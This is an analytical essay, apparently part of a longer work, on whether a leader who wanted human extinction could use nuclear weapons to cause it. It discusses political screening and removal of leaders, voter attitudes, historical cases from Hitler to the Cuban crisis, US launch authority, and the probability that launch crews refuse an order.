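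A candidate who secretly wants human extinction cannot recruit anyone to help bring it about, and must compete against politicians whose supporters know their aims and are eager to help. The candidate must also spend decades working for ordinary goals, many of which make people's lives better. Few people who want extinction would find this plan attractive, and some would presumably come to believe in the goals they had pretended to hold.

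Screening candidates doesn't help if a leader starts to want human extinction only after taking office, because parties and voters would have had nothing to detect. Kallenborn and Ackerman's suggested causes of such a wish include severe depression and trauma, and a head of government can suffer a bereavement, an illness or a humiliating defeat like anyone else. This seems to me the biggest weakness of screening, and only the people around a sitting leader could make up for it.

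### Supporters and removal

Those people have strong reason to act if they find out. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out selectorate theory. They assume that leaders want to stay in office and examine whose support they need. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader must have. In a simple two-party democracy, that is roughly half of the voters, but in a dictatorship it is perhaps a few hundred generals, officials and relatives.

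If the selectorate has *S* members and a rival needs the support of *W* of them, a supporter who defects has roughly a *W/S* chance of a place in the rival's coalition. When that chance is small, members of the existing coalition have a lot to lose and tend to stay loyal. But their loyalty depends on what the leader gives them. Every leader, elected or not, needs supporters who want to go on living, and a leader who plans to kill them has nothing to offer. Even a general with almost no chance of a place under the next ruler would do better to defect.

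However, supporters can only remove such a leader if they discover the plan in time. A leader who expects to be dead within hours has no reason to fear losing office, and so no longer has the usual incentive to keep supporters happy. In a dictatorship, coalition members who only suspect something must also find one another before the leader finds them. The theory therefore gives strong grounds for thinking that an openly omnicidal leader would fall, but much weaker grounds for thinking that a secretive one would.

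Supporters in a democracy can act more safely, but how quickly depends on the constitution. The table compares the American presidency with the British premiership.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the party's candidate | Primary voters, state by state | Party members, after MPs narrow the field |
| Who takes over if the leader dies | The vice president | Whoever the governing party chooses |
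| Who can remove a leader they no longer trust | Nobody, on that ground alone | The governing party or a majority of the House of Commons |
| Who can remove a leader for misconduct or incapacity | Congress by impeachment; the vice president and most of the cabinet for incapacity | The governing party or a majority of the House of Commons |

Removing a US president by impeachment takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has never convicted one. If a president disputes a finding of incapacity, the vice president and cabinet need two-thirds of both houses to keep the president from resuming power. A British party can force out a prime minister simply because it has lost confidence in them, and in 2022 the Conservatives forced Liz Truss to announce her resignation within seven weeks of her taking office. Nearly a third of prime ministers leave office because of politics inside their own party,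 according to an LSE review of research by Samuels and Shugart, but only one of more than 200 changes of president had that cause.

Parliamentary government seems safer against a leader who deteriorates in office, because the party can remove them. It also lets a party install a leader without asking the public. Liz Truss became prime minister on the votes of about 81,000 party members, though her colleagues had worked with her for years. The British system thus trades some scrutiny by voters for more scrutiny by peers. That seems a good trade for this danger, because peers are more likely to notice a change in someone they know. Even so, removing a leader takes days at best, and a nuclear launch order could take effect in minutes.

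### What voters would accept

An omnicidal candidate would have more to hide if voters objected to a leader who was willing to use nuclear weapons. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, 2026) reports a June 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries. Forty-five percent strongly disagreed that using nuclear weapons can be morally justified, and another 20 percent somewhat disagreed. Many scholars call such an aversion a nuclear taboo. Strong disagreement ranged from 70 percent in Slovakia to 25 percent in India, and was 38 percent in the United States.

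Yet 53 percent of the whole sample would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons first, in response to a conventional attack on an ally. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18 percent must have approved of such use while doubting that nuclear use can be moral. Majorities in every country also supported the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog conclude that most people judge by circumstances rather than by an absolute rule.

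Most of these respondents were judging another country's weapons, and none of them could vote on a strike. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 Americans a more concrete choice in autumn 2024. Participants read about an imaginary ground war against Iran that the United States was expected to win. They could continue the war or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. The strike would kill 100,000 civilians in some versions and 2 million in others, and the number of American soldiers who would die if the war went on also varied.

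Support for a nuclear strike rose sharply with the number of American soldiers it would save. About 14 percent of participants preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 people when the article did not mention American deaths, compared with 50 percent when it predicted 40,000 American deaths. For the strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from about 15 to 36 percent. Even to save 100 soldiers, more than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike. Those who favoured harsh policies at home, such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as the least punitive participants.

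Support for a nuclear attack also depended on the alternatives offered. Among people first shown only the strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6 percent preferred it to the ground war. When the researchers added the smaller strike as a third option, total support rose to 40 percent. Some participants described the smaller strike as a bargain. Across the experiments, however, participants chose to continue the ground war about 70 percent of the time.

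These results are a reason to worry about reckless leaders, because a candidate who spoke of using nuclear weapons to save American troops would put off many voters but could still have a large following. They provide little evidence about support for omnicide. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, neither strike could have threatened humanity, and most people who chose a strike wanted to protect their own side. Voters who accept a terrible act to save soldiers would presumably be appalled by a plan that killed those soldiers too.

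### After the election

Voters would also have trouble learning what a candidate intends. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), argues that nuclear deterrence gives politicians a reason to conceal their intentions. A threat to retaliate works only if opponents believe it, so a politician who wants to deter an attack but would never launch must sound like one who would. When a candidate promises to use nuclear weapons if necessary, voters cannot tell whether the candidate means it.

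Voters and parties would find it harder to identify an omnicidal candidate by their views on nuclear weapons than by their views on most other policies. In most areas, the candidate would have to pretend to hold normal views, but the normal view on nuclear weapons already includes a professed willingness to kill millions of people. A candidate who expressed horror at the idea might even look unfit for office.

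Van Buuren argues that the public loses almost all control once a leader is in power. She says citizens can govern by electing representatives, by organising in groups such as parties and unions, and by taking part directly. In a conventional war they keep some power after the fighting starts, because they can refuse to enlist or work in the factories. Only a few people are needed to wage a nuclear war, and it could be over before anyone else could object. Voters can normally punish a bad decision at the next election, but a large nuclear war could destroy the institutions that hold elections. In *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, a shorter version of the argument, van Buuren recalls Richard Nixon's boast in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and millions would be dead in 25 minutes.

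Van Buuren shows that elections cannot control a launch decision as it happens. But they may still keep dangerous people away from the decision, since most of the screening takes place earlier. Some of the loss of control over launches is also avoidable. The usual case for letting one person decide is that a country under attack may have only minutes to respond, but a first strike is rarely so urgent. Van Buuren cites an American estimate from 1985 that a Soviet attack on Europe would leave two or three days to decide. She suggests that legislators or judges could take part in such decisions.

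A leader who wanted extinction and faced no incoming attack would have to order a first strike. A rule requiring more people to consent to first strikes would cover that order without slowing the response to a real attack. No nuclear-armed state is known to have such a rule. A 2010 study that van Buuren cites found that the executive alone held the power to decide in every nuclear-armed state for which information was available.

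## Dangerous leaders who reached power anyway

Parties and voters screen leaders in only some of the nine nuclear-armed states. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes just four of them as democracies. Its figures come from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts.

V-Dem sorts countries into four types. In an electoral democracy, citizens can take part in free and fair elections among several parties (Our World in Data, 2026). In a liberal democracy, the legislature and courts also constrain the executive. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair, and closed autocracies give voters no choice of party for the national leadership.

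| State | V-Dem type, 2025 | How the leader usually gets the job |
|---|---|---|
| France | Liberal democracy | Direct election, usually in two rounds |
| United States | Electoral democracy | Party primaries, then a national election |
| Britain | Electoral democracy | Party selection, then support in the House of Commons |
| Israel | Electoral democracy | Election, then a coalition deal in parliament |
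| India | Electoral autocracy | Election, then support in the lower house |
| Pakistan | Electoral autocracy | Election by parliament, under strong army influence |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | Personal rule, with elections that confirm it |
| China | Closed autocracy | Selection by senior Communist Party figures |
| North Korea | Closed autocracy | Inheritance within the Kim family |

These types classify countries by how democratic they are, which differs from how well they screen their leaders. India counts as an autocracy, yet in 2024 its voters took away the governing party's majority and left the prime minister dependent on coalition partners. Chinese leaders never face voters but go through decades of screening. Xi Jinping spent 25 years in county and provincial posts before he joined the top leadership in 2007. North Korea probably has the weakest screening of the nine. Kim Jong-un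 took over in December 2011, in his twenties, because his father had chosen him.

### Routes around the voters

Vladimir Putin came to power in Russia through an arranged succession. Boris Yeltsin resigned on the last day of 1999 and made Putin acting president. Voters elected Putin in March 2000, but he ran as the incumbent because a small circle around Yeltsin had already chosen him as the successor.

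A coup can also put someone in charge of a nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, overthrew an elected government in October 1999, seventeen months after the country tested its first nuclear weapons. Coups also screen leaders to some extent, because other officers must trust the leader enough to risk their lives. But this screening favours nerve and personal loyalty, which are poor signs of good judgement in a nuclear crisis.

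Leaders can also weaken the checks on them after taking office. Nord and colleagues find that 44 countries are becoming less democratic, including the United States, Britain, India and Pakistan. The American decline is by far the steepest of the four. According to the V-Dem Institute, the country's score for liberal democracy fell by 24 percent in a year, and its world rank dropped from 20th to 51st. Since 2000 only six countries have had a larger one-year fall. Five of those falls followed military coups, and the sixth came after Tunisia's president seized extra powers.

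The part of the score that fell most was Congress's ability to constrain the president, which lost a third of its value and reached its lowest point in more than a century. Elections did not contribute to the drop, because V-Dem rates their quality only in election years. Congress has the final say on removing a president, so if the experts are right, the main remedy for a president who becomes dangerous in office has weakened, even though the election that chose the president was sound. However, the scores are expert judgements, and some raters may have overreacted to a turbulent year.

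### How Hitler became chancellor

Hitler's rise in Germany is the best-documented case of a dangerous leader reaching power through a deal among a few insiders. The Nazi Party won only 2.6 percent of the vote in May 1928. After the Depression reached Germany, it won 18 percent in September 1930, and in July 1932 it became the largest party in parliament with 37 percent. But most voters wanted somebody else, and in the April 1932 presidential election the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, beat Hitler by 53 percent to just under 37.

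German voters could not block Hitler on their own, because the president appointed the chancellor. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler and the Nazi Rise to Power, 1918–1933* describes how Germany had already moved away from parliamentary government. From March 1930, President Hindenburg appointed chancellors who had no majority in parliament and governed through emergency decrees under Article 48 of the constitution. When parliament voted to cancel one of these decrees that July, Hindenburg dissolved parliament. By 1932, a chancellor depended more on the support of Hindenburg, who was 84, than on that of parliament.

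Hindenburg refused to appoint Hitler after the July election, partly because violence by the Nazis' paramilitary force, the SA, alarmed him and his advisers. In November the Nazi vote fell to 33 percent while the Communist vote rose to 17 percent. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the circle around Hindenburg, which included his son, his chief of staff and the former chancellor Franz von Papen, came to believe that only the Nazis could prevent chaos and a Communist takeover. Certain conservative politicians persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler, which he did on 30 January 1933. The museum's *Hitler Comes to Power* explains that these politicians wanted to use the Nazi Party's popularity and wrongly believed they could control Hitler.

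Hitler took office when his party had fewer votes than six months earlier. According to a New York Review of Books review of a book by the historian Timothy Ryback, his schemes kept failing until the last days of January. He might never have become chancellor if a few men had chosen differently. This is some reason to think such outcomes are rare, but it also means that only the judgement of a handful of people stood in his way.

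Ryback's *53 Days* (2026) describes how Hitler then overturned a constitutional democracy in less than eight weeks. The decisive step was the Enabling Act of March 1933, which let him make laws without parliament. According to the Montreal Holocaust Museum, all the Communist deputies and some of the Social Democrats had fled or were under arrest, so they could not vote against it. Some of those who supported the act knew Hitler was dangerous. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *How Hitler Created A Dictatorship in 53 Days* gives the example of Theodor Heuss, who had published a book warning about the Nazis in 1932. Heuss and the four other deputies from his party voted for the act, hoping it would tie Hitler to the existing legal system. By November 1933 voters could choose only a single Nazi list, and when Hindenburg died in August 1934 Hitler took over the presidency as well.

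Secrecy played little part in the deal that brought Hitler to power. He had tried to seize power by force in 1923, and his party openly called for an authoritarian state without Jews. The conservatives who made the deal knew about the parts of Nazism they disliked, but ignored them because Hitler had millions of voters and they had few. A similar deal could in principle bring someone who wanted to kill everyone to power, if that person had a large following and hid the aim, since the conservatives would probably not have made a deal with someone who openly planned to kill them.

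### Malevolent personalities

Hitler may belong to a more general pattern. In 2020 Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argued that people with malevolent personalities often rise to power and do enormous damage there. By malevolence they mean a very high level of at least some of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with an obsession with power or wealth
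- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration
- Psychopathy: callousness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt
- Sadism: pleasure in other people's pain

"Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors", by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, attributes malevolent traits such as narcissism and Machiavellianism to Hitler, Stalin, Mao and other dictators, including Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot, Kim Il-sung and Kim Jong-il. It also suggests that malevolent people might be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, because Machiavellians and narcissists want power more than most people do and may be better at getting it.

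The evidence for these claims varies in quality. Psychologists have measured the four traits in many ordinary people and found that the traits tend to occur together. Studies have also linked them to risk-taking and to support for political violence. There is much less data on national leaders. Althaus and Baumann cite one study which found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force, but it covered only a few dozen presidents, and those who had died could not take a personality test.

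The argument about dictators rests on historical examples. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians and journalists probably look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who caused great harm and may overlook them in leaders who did good. They add that instability or extremist ideology might explain the atrocities better than personality. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders raise the risk of war and similar dangers fairly weak, and are "only somewhat confident" in the connection. That level of confidence seems right, because the examples show that malevolent people can gain power but not how often they do, since nobody has counted those who tried and failed.

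Althaus and Baumann would like psychologists to develop tests of malevolence that people cannot cheat, partly to screen heads of government. An ordinary questionnaire is of little use because a manipulative candidate will lie. Even a good test would raise many false alarms when the trait is rare. Suppose that 1 in 100 candidates is malevolent, and that a test detects 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 candidates, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so about 85 percent of its warnings would be false. Parties would soon learn to ignore the test, or would use it against their rivals.

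Such a test might also miss somebody who wanted human extinction, because malevolence is mainly a warning sign of a reckless leader. Three of the four traits give a person reasons to keep other people alive: a narcissist needs admirers, a Machiavellian needs people to control, and a sadist needs victims. Psychopathy is more worrying because it makes people careless about risk, but careless people don't necessarily want everyone dead. A philosopher who wanted extinction in order to end all suffering might score low on all four traits.

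### Fanatical leaders

More recent work has shifted the emphasis from personality to ideological fanaticism, which combines complete certainty, hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means. By one count, fanatical ideologies were a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest mass killings since 1800. Those ten killings account for about two-thirds of the 266 million deaths in all events that killed more than 100,000 people.

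The count depends on several debatable choices. For instance, it treats the Second World War as three events, and it starts in 1800 and so omits the Mongol conquests, which seem to have needed little ideology. Most historians would still accept that fanaticism contributed to the Holocaust and to Stalin's purges, though it is much harder to say how many people would have died without it.

Fanatics are more dangerous than ordinary tyrants in that some are willing to die for their cause. This could defeat nuclear deterrence, which relies on leaders fearing retaliation. But like most violent groups, fanatics nearly always want some people to survive and enjoy the victory. In 1957 Mao told a meeting of communist parties in Moscow that even if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain and the world would become socialist.

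### Whether a reckless leader would be enough

All this suggests a strong objection to the argument that extinction is hard to cause. An omnicidal actor might only need to help a reckless leader into office and wait for a nuclear war, without becoming president or finding a president who shares the aim. Reckless leaders are much more common than omnicidal ones, and they can campaign openly because millions of people like what they promise. Only the sponsor would have a secret to keep. Officers might also obey more readily, since the leader would have an ordinary reason for going to war, such as defending an ally.

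The objection depends on there being leaders who would accept the destruction of their own country, and there has been at least one. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. The Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, from the Soviet embassy in Havana on the night of 26 October. Castro expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, most likely from the air. He wrote that if the Americans invaded instead, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. In the English text of their exchange, Castro and Khrushchev's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Castro calls an invasion "the moment to eliminate this danger forever", however terrible that would be.

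Khrushchev took this as a proposal for a nuclear first strike, and replied on 30 October that it would have started a world war in which Cuba would have burned first. According to *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (Alekseev, 1962), Castro objected that his suggestion applied only if there were aggression against Cuba and Soviet troops were dying alongside Cubans, and he wondered whether the translation was at fault.

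Alekseev, who had helped to translate the letter, assured Castro in 1962 that the translation was correct. Thirty years later he told a conference in Havana that neither translator had a perfect command of Spanish. *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (Castro, 1962), a milder version that an archive translated back from the Russian, describes an invasion as the right moment to consider eliminating the danger. The dispute has limited importance because, even by Castro's own account, the Soviet Union was to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons, which is first use.

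Castro also understood that a nuclear war would destroy Cuba. dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* quotes a letter of 31 October in which he told Khrushchev that Cubans had known they would be annihilated in a nuclear war, but that this had not led them to ask for the missiles to be withdrawn. In Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the crisis, recalls that Castro, when asked in 1992, said he would have agreed to the use of nuclear weapons and had been certain that Cuba would disappear.

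A leader might exaggerate such resolve thirty years later, but Castro wrote much the same thing in his letter of 31 October, within a week of the danger. The letter is good evidence that a leader may accept national destruction rather than surrender, but it does not show that Castro wanted that destruction. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fidel Castro redux*, when a journalist asked in 2010 whether the advice still seemed logical, Castro said that "it wasn't worth it all".

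### What ruthless leaders want

Khrushchev, not Castro, controlled the missiles, and he refused to strike first. He explained that the Soviet side struggled against imperialism "not in order to die" but to lose as little as possible and win more later. Ruthless leaders usually think this way. They have spent years getting power and want to keep it, live to enjoy it and be remembered. Nuclear war threatens all of this, especially for leaders who want future generations to admire them.

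The record so far fits this. Three of the dictators whom Althaus and Baumann call malevolent had nuclear weapons: Stalin from 1949 until his death in 1953, Mao from 1964 to 1976 and Kim Jong-il from 2006 to 2011. They held them for about 20 years in total, and none used one. If each year carried the same independent risk, that record would rule out only a risk above about 1 in 7 a year, at 95 percent confidence. It is too short to distinguish leaders who would never start a nuclear war from leaders who would start one once in a few decades. The wish to be remembered can also fail to restrain a leader when defeat is certain. In March 1945, Hitler ordered the demolition of what Germans would need to survive.

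### Why a sponsor cannot steer

A sponsor who helped a reckless leader into office would have little control over what happened next. The conservatives who brought Hitler to power held most of the seats in his first cabinet, but this did not give them control over him. Alfred Hugenberg, the leader of their main party, left the government within five months. Kurt von Schleicher, a general who had negotiated with Hitler in 1932 and preceded him as chancellor, was shot dead at home by SS men in June 1934. In Russia, the businessman Boris Berezovsky helped Putin win the presidency in 2000 and fled the country later that year. These are only examples, and sponsors who got what they wanted attract less attention, but leaders do have a reason to get rid of people who think they are owed something.

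The Cuban crisis shows the same difficulty between allies. Castro meant his letter of 26 October to strengthen Khrushchev's resolve. Historians quoted by dwkcommentaries think it did the opposite, because it convinced Khrushchev that an attack was close and that Castro was reckless. Khrushchev also had trouble controlling his own side. On 27 October a Soviet officer in Cuba, urged on by the Cubans, had an American spy plane shot down against Khrushchev's orders. Neither an omnicidal sponsor trying to start a war nor anyone trying to prevent one could count on a leader to do it.

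So the reply to the objection gives much better reason to think that a sponsor would fail to cause extinction than that a sponsor would do no harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious leader has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a nuclear war and a reckless one has a 1 in 100 chance. Over eight years in office, the chance of nuclear war would be about 0.8 percent under the cautious leader and about 7.7 percent under the reckless one. If half of such wars became general, and 1 in 100 general wars left no survivors, the chance of extinction under the reckless leader would be about 4 in 10,000. The sponsor would be about 200 times as likely to get a nuclear war with survivors as to get extinction. Those wars alone give voters good reason to keep reckless leaders out of office, whether or not a leader's backers want humanity to end.

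## What happens when a leader orders a nuclear strike

A leader who wants a nuclear war needs other people to pass on the order and fire the missiles, so the attack depends on whether they obey. The American system is the easiest to study because people who worked in it have described it in public. Knight-Boyle interviewed two of them at length for *All the King's Weapons*, a September 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists. General Robert Kehler once ran Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, and Greg Weaver was a senior nuclear policy official on the staff of the Joint Chiefs.

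### How one person came to decide

Sole authority began as a way to prevent nuclear use. President Harry Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of building the bomb, drafted the order, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference".

Truman took control of the bomb's use after the second one fell on Nagasaki. On 10 August 1945 Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The army chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote back that nobody was to drop it on Japan "without express authority from the President". That day Truman told the cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

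A 1946 law moved the bombs from the army to a civilian commission. The weapons had no locks at the time, so anyone who held one could set it off. When defence officials asked for them back during the Berlin blockade of 1948, Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted the rule that the president would decide on the use of atomic weapons "when he considers such decision to be required". Allies got no veto. Britain's prime minister flew to Washington in 1950 to ask for a written promise of consultation, but Truman stated only a desire to keep him informed.

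The main argument for sole presidential authority is now speed, but the need for speed once led presidents to share that authority. Dwight Eisenhower let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him in time. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson's advisers thought this far too dangerous, and he changed the orders. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal advance authorization seems to have ended in 1992.

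A government can share the power to launch in two opposite ways. It can let each of several commanders launch alone, which increases the number of people who could misuse the power, or it can require two people to agree, so that neither can misuse it alone. Eisenhower chose the first approach, and later presidents were right to abandon it. Most reformers today want the second, which the United States has never applied to the president.

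### From the president to the crews

An officer follows the president everywhere with a briefcase that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. In outline, an order would go through four steps.

1. The president confers with advisers, normally including the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command. The president does not have to ask for their advice or follow it.
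2. The president picks one of the prepared options or asks for a new one.
3. The president proves their identity to a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, with a code from a personal card.
4. The command centre sends a coded message to the launch crews, who check that it is genuine and then launch.

The code on the card, often called "the nuclear codes", only confirms that the caller is the president. The command centre could send the launch message about a minute after getting the order. Land-based missiles could launch within a few minutes and submarine missiles in about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall them once launched.

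The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that the network behind a nuclear strike order includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Much of it exists to stop people without authority from using a weapon, and Knight-Boyle thinks it does this well. Because a president has that authority, any protection against a president's order has to come from people rather than from these systems.

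The prepared options would also be poorly suited to causing extinction. Planners write each one to meet a president's objectives, and lawyers check it against the law of war. None is likely to include attacks on dozens of countries that have no quarrel with the United States. Planners can put together a small new strike fairly quickly, but in a crisis they would not have time to prepare one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new aims, which lawyers would also have to review. In practice, a president who wanted to kill everyone would have to start an ordinary nuclear war and hope that it caused extinction.

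### Minutes to decide, or all day

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between the military waking up the president and the president waking up the military.

In the first case, satellites and radars have picked up what looks like an attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Warning and launching would use up some of that time, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "not designed to debate the decision". Officers would already have seen the warning, and almost all of them would probably obey an order to retaliate, even if the warning was false, because they would not know that it was.

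In the second case, the president calls the command centre and asks for a nuclear strike when no attack is on its way to the United States, so nobody has to hurry. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that as commander he would first have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were involved. If not, he would have stopped to find out what was going on, starting with his own operations centre. He thinks whoever takes such a call should say they need more information and bring in other senior officials, rather than begin by saying no.

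They would also have to consider the law, because American officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Under the law of war, a nuclear strike must be necessary for a military purpose, it must distinguish military targets from civilians, and the harm to civilians must not be out of proportion to the military gain. The lawyers' earlier review does not settle whether a strike is lawful, because one that would be lawful in response to an attack could be plainly unlawful without one.

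Weaver is confident that this is enough. "You can't just start a nuclear war because you feel like it", he said. Kehler could not imagine the officers at the command centre replying "You got it, boss" to an illegal order. He thought it was possible in theory but implausible.

Both men know the system from the inside, and they are probably right about what would happen on a day with no crisis. A president who asked for a nuclear strike then without explanation would seem ill, and the people on the call would have families in the cities an enemy would hit in return. Still, both men are predicting how colleagues would behave in a situation none of them has faced.

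### Where the law gets murky

The Congressional Research Service says that neither the military nor Congress can overrule a launch order, and that doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. It finds no legal barrier to using nuclear weapons first, apart from the law of war. So although officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, they have no general right to refuse one they consider unwise.

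An officer who refuses the order also takes a personal risk. Disobeying a lawful order can be punished by up to five years' confinement in peacetime and by death in wartime. Brookings describes any officer who ignored a presidential order as being in open insubordination. A court might later agree that the order was unlawful, but the officer would have to decide whether to obey before any court ruled.

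*The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) points to a related gap in military doctrine. Officers have a clear rule to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but no comparable rule for orders that look lawful yet raise constitutional concerns. Many of the orders a reckless president might give in a real conflict would be of the second kind.

War makes refusal much harder to justify. Weaver thought, for example, that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians but saved 170 million Americans would be proportionate. A president would have to convince officers that the strike would have that effect, but those officers would not be lawyers and might have little time. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president who simply went crazy, but he thought there was much less protection against one who behaved erratically during a war.

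This supports the earlier worry that officers would obey far more readily in a grave crisis than in calm years. Nobody knows how large the difference is, but Kehler and Weaver's reassurance applies mainly to calm years.

Knight-Boyle also argues that much of the protection consists of habits, such as calling a conference and listening to lawyers, and that an administration that disregards other norms might disregard these. She cites the pardons for about 1,500 people involved in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol and the mass dismissals of federal employees in 2025, but adds that none of this is known to have affected the launch system directly. These events are a reason for caution about the future, but only weak evidence about how officers would respond to an order today.

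### The arithmetic of refusal

The number of people needed to launch land-based missiles is less of a safeguard than one might expect. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. According to Knight-Boyle, each crew that obeys casts a vote to launch, and two votes are enough. The threshold is presumably low so that an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by destroying a few of the crews.

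The launch is therefore blocked only if at least four of the five crews refuse. If each crew refuses independently with probability *q*, then

P(blocked) = q⁵ + 5q⁴(1 − q)

The first term is the chance that all five crews refuse, and the second is the chance that exactly four do. If each crew refuses half the time, the two terms add up to 6/32, or about 19 percent.

| Chance that each crew refuses | Chance that the squadron's launch is blocked |
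|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 90% | 92% |

The United States has nine such squadrons. If crews refused half the time, seven squadrons would launch on average, and the chance that none launched would be about 1 in 3.5 million.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the crews decide independently. If all five crews always decided alike, the launch would be blocked half the time. The result also changes if each officer, rather than each crew, independently refuses half the time. Both members of a crew must act together, so a crew would obey only one time in four, and the chance of a block would rise to 63 percent. Launching from a submarine reportedly takes four people, any of whom could stop it. If each independently refused half the time, the launch would be blocked 94 percent of the time.

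But a refusal rate of one half is far too high for crews who receive a valid order. Missile officers sit in underground bunkers and would not know why the president had given the order or whether an attack was under way. A crew that refused whenever it lacked an explanation would never launch. Feaver also told the Senate in 2017 that people in the chain of command presume such orders to be legal. The first row of the table is probably closer to the truth than the second, and even the first may be too hopeful.

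Refusal therefore matters mainly higher up, among the senior officers at the command centre and Strategic Command. They would know whether any missiles were coming, and they could ask the president why he or she wanted to launch. If they did not send the order, the crews would not receive it. These officers have also gone through decades of promotion and scrutiny, which Mukunda calls filtration and which the presidency does not require. Whether the military obeys therefore depends on the judgement of a few well-screened people. That is a better safeguard than luck, but a much weaker one than the dozens of separate chances to refuse that one might expect from the number of crews.

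### Hitler's demolition order

In one famous case, subordinates obstructed a leader who was ready to ruin his own country. On 19 March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of German industry, transport and supplies that the Allies might use. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, travelled to urge generals, party officials and factory managers not to comply. At the end of the month he persuaded Hitler to put his ministry in charge of carrying out the order, and used that power to limit the damage.

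Speer is the main source for much of this, and he first told the story in public while on trial for his life. Historians think he exaggerated his own part. Whatever his role, many managers, workers and local officials failed to carry out Hitler's order, partly because they had their own reasons to protect the places where they lived and partly because the Allied armies were advancing too fast for thorough demolition.

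The case is encouraging about motives, because even officials who had served Hitler for twelve years wanted Germany to survive him. But many of them had helped to enslave and kill foreigners on his orders, and Speer had used forced labour on a huge scale. They balked when the victims would be their own people. A nuclear strike would kill foreigners first, and the officers' own families would die only if the other side retaliated. Fear for their families should therefore restrain officers far more in a strike on Russia than in one on a country without nuclear weapons.

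Speer also had weeks to stall, and demolition needed thousands of people across the country to cooperate. A nuclear order needs far fewer people and much less time. The quiet obstruction that worked in 1945 would have little chance, so somebody would have to refuse openly and at once.

### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Two American episodes are closer to the case of a leader ordering a nuclear strike. In 1974 Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and behaving erratically as he lost his hold on the presidency. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, told military officials to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers involved in nuclear command to call him if Donald Trump ordered a launch. He also assured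 his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack.

Neither president gave such an order, so these episodes are not direct evidence of whether one would be obeyed. But in both cases, people around the president noticed that something seemed wrong and tried to act on it. This partly addresses the worry that a leader might become dangerous only after taking office, when parties and voters have already screened them. However, the signs in both cases were public and dramatic, and a president who had calmly decided that humanity should end might show no such signs.

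Knight-Boyle points out that officers would have had no obligation to follow Schlesinger's or Milley's instructions, and that the two may have had little legal power to stop an order once they heard of it. Milley later told Congress in a memo that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the memo, the chairman would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed.

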